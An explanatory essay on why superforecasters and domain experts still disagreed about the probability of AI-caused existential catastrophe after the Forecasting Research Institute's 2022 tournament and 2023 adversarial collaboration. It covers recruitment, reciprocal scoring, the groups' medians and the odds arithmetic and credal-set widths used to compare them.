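# Why superforecasters and domain experts still disagree about AI risk after structured debate, and how wide a set of probabilities should stay

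## The two groups, the disputed probability and what a credal set is

People who have thought hard about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to destroy humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has run two studies in which some of them debated the question. The first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ("the tournament"), ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants and covered nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. The second, an adversarial collaboration ("the collaboration"), ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants and covered only AI.

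*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week collaboration in which participants read background material, debated on an online forum and met opponents in one-to-one video calls, most of them moderated. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% in one group and 20% in the other. The two medians were hardly closer than at the start.

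The remaining gap is puzzling, because one might expect intelligent people who exchange reasons for two months to end up closer together. It is also a practical problem for anyone who has to act on the answer, because they must choose between using one group's number, averaging the two, and keeping a whole range of probabilities.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The record goes back to a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Six teams put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical events, months to a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of online volunteers. After the first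 year it grouped the top 2% into elite teams, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* describes. These forecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, even though some had presumably been lucky and could be expected to slip back toward the average (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*).

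Domain experts are participants whom the institute chose for their knowledge of AI or another risk under study, regardless of their forecasting record. The tournament's experts included well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. The argument for trusting them is that they understand the subject, and skill at predicting elections may not help much in judging whether a future AI system would pursue dangerous goals.

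The evidence that superforecasters beat experts at the experts' own subjects is weaker than its reputation. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed the studies and found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple models, but surprisingly little robust evidence that they beat domain experts.

Neither group has a forecasting record that stretches to 2100. Most evidence on human forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The period from the collaboration to the end of 2100 is about 130 times as long. The limited evidence on longer-range forecasts shows that experts have beaten simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years on some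 types of question, though with much less accuracy than they managed within two years. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, writes that there is also little evidence of superforecasters' accuracy on technical subjects like AI, or on events unlike those in their record.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which set out ideas for such tournaments, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expected experts to be better at identifying warning signs but also to raise more false alarms, by predicting events that fit their theories.

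The collaboration's two groups match this division only roughly. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given AI-caused extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and several also had strong public forecasting records. To find them, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, and looked for people likely to put the risk above 10%. Their 20% median therefore doesn't estimate what AI experts in general believe. The word "skeptic" can also mislead, since one member of that group wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

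### What the debate was meant to do

Structured deliberation is discussion under rules, in which forecasters typically commit to a number and a reason on their own, compare reasons with a team, and then revise. The hope behind the tournament, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* summarised it, was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would complement each other and let the two groups converge on good forecasts. In theory, too, if each side holds evidence that the other lacks, an honest exchange leaves both with more evidence in common, and their probabilities should usually move closer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that it would be puzzling if ideal reasoners of this kind failed to move.

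Because people can converge on a mistake, Karger and colleagues proposed to reward an argument by how much it improved its readers' accuracy. Suppose a reader puts an event at 30%, reads the argument and moves to 50%. If the event happens, the squared error of the forecast falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the argument scores 0.24. If the event does not happen, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and the argument scores −0.16. The argument's overall score is the average over all its readers. This works for a question that resolves next year, but nobody can compute the score for a catastrophe by 2100 in time to reward anyone, so the designers needed substitutes for the questions that mattered most.

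The same paper concedes that even teams of superforecasters struggle to resolve deep disagreements, and it names adversarial collaboration as the standard remedy. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman devised the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania describes three steps:

1. Each side states the other's position in a way that the other accepts as fair.
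2. The two sides design a test together, and agree beforehand that its result could change their minds.
3. They publish the result jointly, whoever it favours.

In psychology the test is usually an experiment. No experiment can test whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so the institute asked participants to look for cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer is expected to change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. The collaboration focused on cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

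Kahneman came to think that even successful adversarial collaborations change few minds. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls an early dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in an effect they were studying. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When that result came out, as he had predicted, she would find a way within minutes to reconcile it with her view. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory and it went against him. He still valued these collaborations because opponents push for tests that expose a theory's weak points, and they tend to part on better terms.

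### Three events that are easy to confuse

The two studies covered different disasters. Participants in both estimated how likely AI is to cause the event by 2100, and those in the tournament also gave estimates for earlier dates.

| Study | Event | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament | Catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years |
| Tournament | Extinction | Humanity dies out, or the world's population falls below 5,000 |
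| Collaboration | Existential catastrophe | Humanity dies out, or suffers an "unrecoverable collapse" |

The collaboration defined unrecoverable collapse as either world economic output below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or a human population below 1 million. Either condition has to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years without a break.

These definitions classify some outcomes differently and leave others out. If AI cut humanity to 4,000 people whose descendants repopulated the planet, the tournament would count it as extinction, but the collaboration would not count it. A population stuck at 500,000 for a million years would be an existential catastrophe in the collaboration but not extinction in the tournament. A world in which AI takes control and leaves a large, productive human population alive meets none of the three definitions, although many people would call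 it a disaster. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the collaboration partly because they had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover.

So the probability of one event cannot be used as the probability of another. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave catastrophe from AI a 12% chance and extinction 3%, and the median superforecaster gave them 2.13% and 0.38%. Comparing the experts' 12% with the superforecasters' 0.38% would make the dispute look several times larger than it was. Figures for different events are easy to confuse. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, recalls the tournament's figures for extinction from AI as 6% and 1%, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause.

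Comparisons with outside estimates need even more care. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for AI covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a broader event, and runs to 2120. The term "p(doom)", meaning someone's probability of an AI catastrophe, has no fixed definition. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use it for literal extinction and others use it more broadly.

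### Odds and powers of ten

Odds are better than percentages for comparing the two sides' forecasts, because one side's numbers are so close to zero. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If a bag holds one red ball and ten white ones, the probability of drawing red is 1 in 11, about 9%, and the odds are 1 to 10. Adding ninety more white balls lowers the probability to just under 1% and the odds to 1 to 100. The odds have fallen by a factor of ten, or one power of ten.

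The collaboration's two medians, 20% and 0.12%, are equivalent to odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. The first odds are 208 times the second, a gap of about 2.3 powers of ten. In the tournament, the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction was about 0.9 powers of ten. The larger gap does not mean that the dispute had grown, because the two projects asked about different events and the institute picked the collaboration's participants for their disagreement.

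How much the two groups seem to converge depends on whether the gap between them is measured in percentage points or in powers of ten in the odds. If the concerned group's median fell from 20% to 10%, the gap would halve in percentage points but shrink by only about 0.35 powers of ten, out of 2.3. If the skeptics' median rose from 0.12% to 1.2% instead, the gap would barely change in percentage points but shrink by a full power of ten.

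Karger also says in the same interview that forecasting researchers do not know how to elicit very low probabilities well. The wording of the question may matter a great deal. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited a survey of the general public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that the effect had surprised the team, but guessed that it would be weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That guess seems plausible, but even a much weaker effect could move the low end of the range by a factor of ten or more.

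### Credal sets

Someone with a precise opinion has a single probability function: a rule that gives each event one number, in such a way that the numbers fit together. (If rain has a 30% chance, no rain has 70%.) A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one person's or group's uncertainty. The lower probability of an event is the lowest number that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. Width is the distance between them, measured here in powers of ten of the odds:

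width = log₁₀ (odds at the upper probability ÷ odds at the lower probability)

The simplest credal set for the collaboration contains two probability functions. One assigns existential catastrophe the skeptics' median probability, 0.12%, and the other assigns it the concerned group's median, 20%. These are the set's lower and upper probabilities, and its width is about 2.3. Adding functions for every probability in between would not change these three numbers.

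A single probability has a width of zero. Getting one from the two medians requires pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities by a fixed rule, and the result depends heavily on the rule. The plain average of the two percentages is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 1.7%. Either figure also doesn't show that the groups disagree, since two people who both said 10% would produce the same 10% average.

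A credal set assigns no weights to the probabilities in it. A range from 0.12% to 20% does not imply that the middle is more likely than the ends, or that the true value has a stated chance of falling inside the range. A credal set also differs from a confidence interval around a group's median. The tournament's intervals for total extinction risk were narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends, but they measure how precisely the sample estimates that median, not how unsure each forecaster was.

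The width of a credal set matters because a decision-maker has to compare the options under every probability function in it. A precaution that is worth taking only if the risk exceeds 1% is clearly justified when the set runs from 5% to 20%, but in doubt when it runs from 0.12% to 20%. A wider set leaves more choices in doubt, so more depends on the decision-maker's rule for such cases, such as preparing for the worst probability in the set.

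## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer of 2021, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to run the tournament. Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which contains his estimates for each major risk, and some people claimed to have foreseen COVID-19. But Karger recalls in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of a large group's views on such disasters. They found only estimates from individual authors, think-tank reports and a quick poll at a conference, and the definitions of an AI disaster ranged from annoyance to extinction. The team spent about six months writing its own definitions.

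### Recruitment, stages and prizes

Tetlock's team first advertised the project under another name. On the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the team told applicants that they would compete on accuracy and also on how persuasive their reasons were. It contacted laboratories, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Analysts went through their publications and work histories and chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 who studied long-run risks in general. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. (Hadshar gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but that must be the wrong way round, since the same post reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.)

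Karger calls this a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk, so the experts were probably more concerned than their fields as a whole. But other selection effects may have narrowed the measured gap between the two groups. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they didn't think the risks were serious, and some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks.

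The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone revised.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

Participants also wrote down their reasons at every stage, in more than five million words altogether. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) counts 172 questions in the tournament. One participant counted 59, so the larger figure presumably treats each date as a separate question. Everyone had to answer the existential risk questions for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest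 AI training run would cost. The organisers kept pathogens out of the main tournament because the funders feared that the discussion might spread dangerous information, and asked about those risks in separate surveys without debate.

Some of the prize money rewarded persuasion, going to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. The institute also held money in escrow to pay for accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe.

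### How to reward a forecast about 2100

That kind of payment doesn't work for forecasts about 2100, because the result comes too late to reward anyone. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues had argued for using reciprocal scoring instead, which pays people for predicting what others will forecast.

For each long-run question, participants gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers paid nothing for participants' own probabilities and scored the two predictions by how close they came to each group's actual forecasts. Suppose two AI experts both put extinction from AI at 10%. One predicts a median of 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for the experts, and the other predicts 0.5% and 3%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the second expert would have earned a better score.

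This might encourage forecasters to work honestly on the question itself. If you can't see a group's forecasts but think its members reason well, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right answer. The choice of group matters a great deal. Karger gives the example of predicting what a random person in New York City thinks about a complicated subject. You might just say 50%, whatever you believed yourself.

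Karger describes an experiment that supports the method. He and his coauthors split 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and asked them short-run questions. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group.

That is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to try harder on questions where superforecasters are known to be good, but it can't establish that superforecasters are good at questions about 2100. If the target group shares a mistake, the method rewards people for reproducing it. It also fails to reward honest forecasts from anyone who thinks the group is biased. To score well, an expert who believes that superforecasters are too quick to dismiss AI risk should predict the low probability she expects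 them to give, so her score reflects how well she knows their opinions.

The headline medians are of participants' own probabilities, which they were not paid for. The tournament's payments incentivised long-run forecasts only indirectly, by giving people a reason to think about the same questions, although Hadshar describes those forecasts as incentivised.

### The medians by 2100

The table shows the AI forecasts alongside those for other risks. The nuclear figures come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation), and the natural pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* In each row for a single risk, the experts specialise in that risk.

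| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |

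The gap on AI extinction is about eightfold, and the gap on nuclear extinction is almost as large. The AI dispute differs because the groups also disagree strongly about catastrophe. Dividing a group's extinction median by its catastrophe median roughly estimates how often it expects a catastrophe to end in extinction. For AI, the result is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, which are fairly close. For nuclear weapons, it is about 7% and 2%. The AI dispute is therefore mostly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, while the nuclear dispute is more about whether anyone would survive the worst wars. This fits the finding that uncertainty about nuclear winter drove much of the disagreement on nuclear extinction. The calculation is crude, because a ratio of medians is not a real conditional probability and the tournament had only about a dozen nuclear experts.

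The superforecasters and experts nearly agreed about the risk from natural pathogens, with the superforecasters slightly more worried. They disagreed far more about extinction from engineered pathogens, to which the experts gave a median probability of 1% and the superforecasters 0.01%. That comparison is unreliable, though, because only 14 biorisk experts answered the survey before the tournament and 7 afterwards.

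The groups hardly differed on risks with good historical data. Both put the probability of extinction from non-human causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not simply giving higher probabilities for every risk.

The AI gap also depends on the date. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%), about 37 times for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and eight times for 2100. Some of the dispute must therefore be about timing, but a survey after the tournament suggests that the arrival date of advanced AI explains little of it. Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters and about two dozen AI experts estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose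 from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, still a sixfold gap.

The gap narrowed to threefold when survey respondents assumed that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The superforecasters again said 1%, and the experts said 3%. In the tournament, the AI experts had given such growth a 25% chance by 2100, and the superforecasters had given it 2% to 3%. Much of the disagreement about extinction may be about whether AI will transform the economy that abruptly, although the expert sample is small and the survey didn't define extinction in detail.

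Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians. There is very little research on whether people forecast very unlikely events accurately, and self-selection may have skewed both groups. A survey of several hundred members of the public shows how unstable such estimates can be. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was at first 2%, between the two groups' medians. After they were shown eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, it fell to 1 in 30 million. In a later version without the least likely examples, several people picked the lowest number on offer, perhaps meaning only "very unlikely". As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knew how far their medians would fall.

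### How far the debate moved the two groups

In the first stage, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but in base-10 log odds it shrank only from 1.1 to 0.9. All of the narrowing came from the experts, because the superforecasters' median also fell.

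Karger doubts that the change means much. It is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes the forecasts are independent, and the participants had spent months talking to one another. News during those months may also have reassured some experts. He also reports some narrowing on AI extinction by 2050 and on extinction from any cause. The team had too few early forecasts on the shorter-run questions to compare the start with the end.

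Dropout makes the movement even harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The final AI extinction medians still cover 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters, nearly everyone who started, so they apparently include the last forecasts of people who had left. Some of the experts who left may never have debated a superforecaster. Karger accepts that dropout is a big problem for measuring persuasion, and that the tournament may have understated how much a full debate would change minds. He worries less about the final medians, because the people who stayed changed their forecasts little and he suspects the same would have been true of those who left.

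The institute contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most of them did not change their forecasts.

### Lower risks from people who predicted others well

In both groups, the participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. If skill at predicting other people's forecasts reflects good judgment in general, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers.

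It is a weak reason, partly because the top fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters had better scores overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

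Another, simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think roughly as they do. Most participants in the tournament gave low risks, so someone who put the risk at 20% and made that assumption would guess too high when predicting others' forecasts and lose points, while someone at 0.3% would predict the superforecasters' answers well without any insight into their thinking. The pattern would look the same whichever of them was right about AI.

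The original report, from 2023, left the failure to converge as an open puzzle. In the 2025 version of the study, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when the outcome would come too late for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. Their evidence is that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

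Both observations fit the theory, but forecasters with no such bias could also produce them. Anyone who expects AI progress to accelerate will give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Karger himself says in the interview that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. Worried people would produce the overestimates if they assumed that others shared their worries.

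The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, reviewed the 2023 report and later used the AI model Claude to compare the two versions. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, it said that some changes may reflect its reviewers' suggestions, but that the team had not adopted several major ones, including a request for more statistical inference.

### What critics and participants said

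Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's median, and he looked for a reason to dismiss the results. He didn't think bad incentives could explain them, and he rejected incompetence as an explanation because both groups gave similar, sensible answers on questions with clear past data. He objected more seriously that many participants had little previous exposure to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with many other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

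Alexander also asked whether the forecasts were already out of date by 2023. The estimate for an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had risen from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. Raising the superforecasters' 2.13% by the same factor gives about 5%, still well below the experts' 12%. He concluded that the disagreement was real, and lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%.

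Much of his case rests on the account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with. He could see only a small part of the tournament, and the expert group did include published AI researchers, so his account is better evidence about his team than about the whole sample. It still matters because superforecasters can learn only from the experts they meet.

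McCluskey also thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. They asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who could not see how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the problem began to look solvable.

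Damien Laird, another participant, blamed the format. He had often changed his mind in conversation, but couldn't remember doing so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up a chat server and calls to explore the disagreements. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, described spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. The dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Several participants said they lost motivation as the months went on, which is unfortunate because the tournament brought superforecasters and experts together only in the third stage.

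Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, agrees that the quality varied. Some exchanges impressed him, and others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one typical failure, an expert would cite Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, and the two would get no further. But he notes that critics can always say participants should have engaged more, and he believes these experts and superforecasters put more work into the subject than those in any earlier study.

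He concedes more on the design, and would now ask fewer questions, give the debates more structure and choose experts from a well-defined population. These concessions don't show that a better debate would have closed the gap. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-run questions, but this doesn't settle who was right about 2100. To find out whether shallow engagement was the problem, the institute needed people who would spend weeks on AI alone, and it recruited them for the collaboration in 2023.

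## The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute kept the new study small so that it could give every participant moderators, video calls and plenty of time with opponents. The study ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and governments and the public were starting to react, which affected the results.

### Recruiting people who disagreed

The skeptics had all taken part in the tournament, where their well-argued forecasts and cooperative manner impressed the research team or other participants. To find the concerned group, the organisers started with Open Philanthropy's recommendations, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists, including people at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, and Epoch, which studies trends in AI.

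Some participants' initial forecasts fell outside the cut-offs of 1% for skeptics and 10% for concerned participants. Three of the concerned participants started at 10% or lower, and two of the skeptics started above 1%. The most worried skeptic started at 3% and the least worried concerned participant at 4%.

Because the organisers selected people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't measure the spread of expert opinion. The tournament's AI experts had a median of 3% for extinction, lower than every concerned participant's starting forecast. The tournament's superforecasters had a median of 0.38%, nearly four times the skeptics' starting median of 0.10%, even though the skeptics were forecasting a mostly broader event. So the collaboration's participants were more extreme on both sides than the tournament's typical forecasters. The collaboration can still show how much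 debate moves people who disagree this strongly.

### Eight weeks of reading, calls and forecasts

The organisers asked the skeptics to prepare by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that the funder's staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

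Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator. Eleven pairs meeting every two weeks would have held 44 calls, so most of the planned ones apparently took place. Between calls, participants proposed cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones.

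The rest of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Rosenberg and colleagues reprint some of the exchanges under aliases. In one, a skeptic called Kim argued that AI able to do AI research might not speed up progress much. Kim's reason was that AI companies could already hire far more clever people than they do, so a shortage of talent can't be what holds them back. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that good researchers are scarce and take years to train, whereas a company could run many copies of a capable AI cheaply. Dean, another skeptic, objected that data centres and chip factories would still take years to build. Kim answered Xander that Google could afford more researchers and evidently doesn't think they are worth it.

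Nobody in this exchange conceded much, but they responded to each other's actual arguments. This was a clear improvement on the exchanges about Ord's estimate that Karger remembered from the tournament. Laird had complained about delays like the four-day one here, but these participants could also talk by video call.

The organisers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week, or 24 to 80 hours over the whole project, and paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most the organisers would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31, or about four a week. The skeptics' extra reading and expert sessions explain part of the difference, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and written reasons.

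This imbalance limits what the collaboration can test. After the tournament, some readers suspected that superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, and others suspected that the experts spent too much time among people who shared their worries. The collaboration tests the first suspicion fairly well, since the typical skeptic spent the equivalent of two full working weeks on it, much of that on material chosen by people who take the risk seriously. It tests the second less well, because the concerned participants spent less than half as much time, and Rosenberg and colleagues describe no reading list or expert sessions that would have given them the skeptics' case in the same depth.

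### Who moved, and why

The table gives each group's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Measure | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | Median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics | Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics | Range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned | Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned | Range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

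Two of these figures need correcting. The lowest starting forecast, one in a billion, was a typing error by a skeptic who meant one in a million. The concerned group's final forecasts, which Rosenberg and colleagues list person by person, average 23.4%, not 23.8%, a difference too small to matter.

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised them. Three of the six gave policy as the reason:

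- One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes had shifted and a slowdown in AI research now looked more likely.
- One went from 25% to 20%, because people in relevant positions were taking the risk more seriously than expected.
- One went from 21% to 18%, after thinking harder about regulation, which the original forecast had left out.

These three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's forecasts fell in total. Of the other three, one went from 65% to 55% after forum discussions and quick forecasts on cruxes drew their attention to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, at least for a while. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that *Homo sapiens* had a less bleak record of wiping out other human species than they had believed. The last went from 4% to 2.4% and gave no reason.

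Only one of the six clearly credited the collaboration. The project may have prompted some of the other changes indirectly, for instance by giving the third person on the list a reason to think about regulation. But most of the fall looks like a response to the news of April and May 2023, and these people might have made the same change without ever speaking to a skeptic.

The medians depend on even less, because in a group of 11 the median is just the sixth-highest forecast. In the concerned group, the same participant was sixth at the start and at the end, so the median's whole change, from 25% to 20%, came from that person lowering their forecast because of the reaction to AI risk outside the study.

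Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected the typing error. The skeptic with the largest rise in percentage points went from 0.4% to 1.1%. They had come to worry that conflict might break out during a period when AI systems have growing control over people but are not yet clearly superior. They also gave more weight to the possibility that an AI would have no connection with humans. The skeptic whose final forecast was the median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, partly because AI might prove so useful that people deploy it in dangerous settings.

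Some skeptics changed their forecasts in response to other participants. One doubled their forecast because most participants' forecasts were higher, citing "wisdom of the crowds", but still ended at 0.02%, below their initial forecast. Another raised theirs after discussing whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, and after hearing that someone else's estimate was higher than expected. The same participant later lowered their forecast to 2%, below their initial 3%, because regulation seemed likely to restrict open-source work and slow the technology. Much the same news had reassured the concerned group.

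Others changed their forecasts because they had reread the question. One skeptic raised theirs after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died long afterwards. While preparing for a call, the same skeptic worked out that world output below $1 trillion a year would imply the deaths of at least 85% of humanity, and brought the forecast back down from 0.3% to 0.2%.

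The most instructive change came from a skeptic who began at one in 100 million. On a call, this participant raised the question of how likely they were to change their forecast in the next seven years. They thought the chance was about 50%, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. Then they saw the problem. A consistent forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts you expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If there is a 50% chance that you will later hold a higher number, today's forecast must be at least half that number. The skeptic raised the forecast tenfold, and later tenfold again, to one in a million. Neither step had much to do with new facts about AI. (The participant said the second had "very little in the way of logic".)

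Small shifts seem to be common in adversarial collaborations. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and asked whether either side had changed its views. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

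By that standard the AI collaboration doesn't look unusual. Fifteen of its 22 participants deliberately changed their number, although mostly by amounts that few people would call a change of mind. The comparison is loose, because the scholars' projects generally produced new data that bore on the dispute, and the AI collaboration could not. Isch and colleagues also heard only from people whose projects had reached publication or come close, who may have been more flexible than most. (Tetlock worked on both studies.)

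### Two measures of the same narrowing

The gap between the two medians shrank by about 20%, from 24.9 percentage points (25 − 0.10) at the start to 19.9 (20 − 0.12) at the end.

The concerned group started with odds of 1 to 3 and the skeptics with odds of 1 to 999. The first odds are 333 times the second, a gap of 2.52 powers of ten (log₁₀ 333). By the end the ratio was 208, a gap of 2.32 powers of ten. On this measure the gap shrank by only about 8%.

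| | Start | End | Narrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Ratio of the odds | 333 | 208 | |
| Gap in powers of ten | 2.52 | 2.32 | 8% |

The measures differ because the skeptics' median is so close to zero. In percentage points, the gap nearly equals the concerned group's median, so when that median fell by a fifth, the gap did too. The skeptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% accounts for only 0.02 of the 5 points by which the gap narrowed. In powers of ten, the gap depends on the ratio of the two groups' odds. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, which narrowed the gap by 0.12 powers of ten, and the skeptics' odds rose by a fifth, which narrowed it by another 0.08. The skeptics' change makes up about 40% of the narrowing on this scale.

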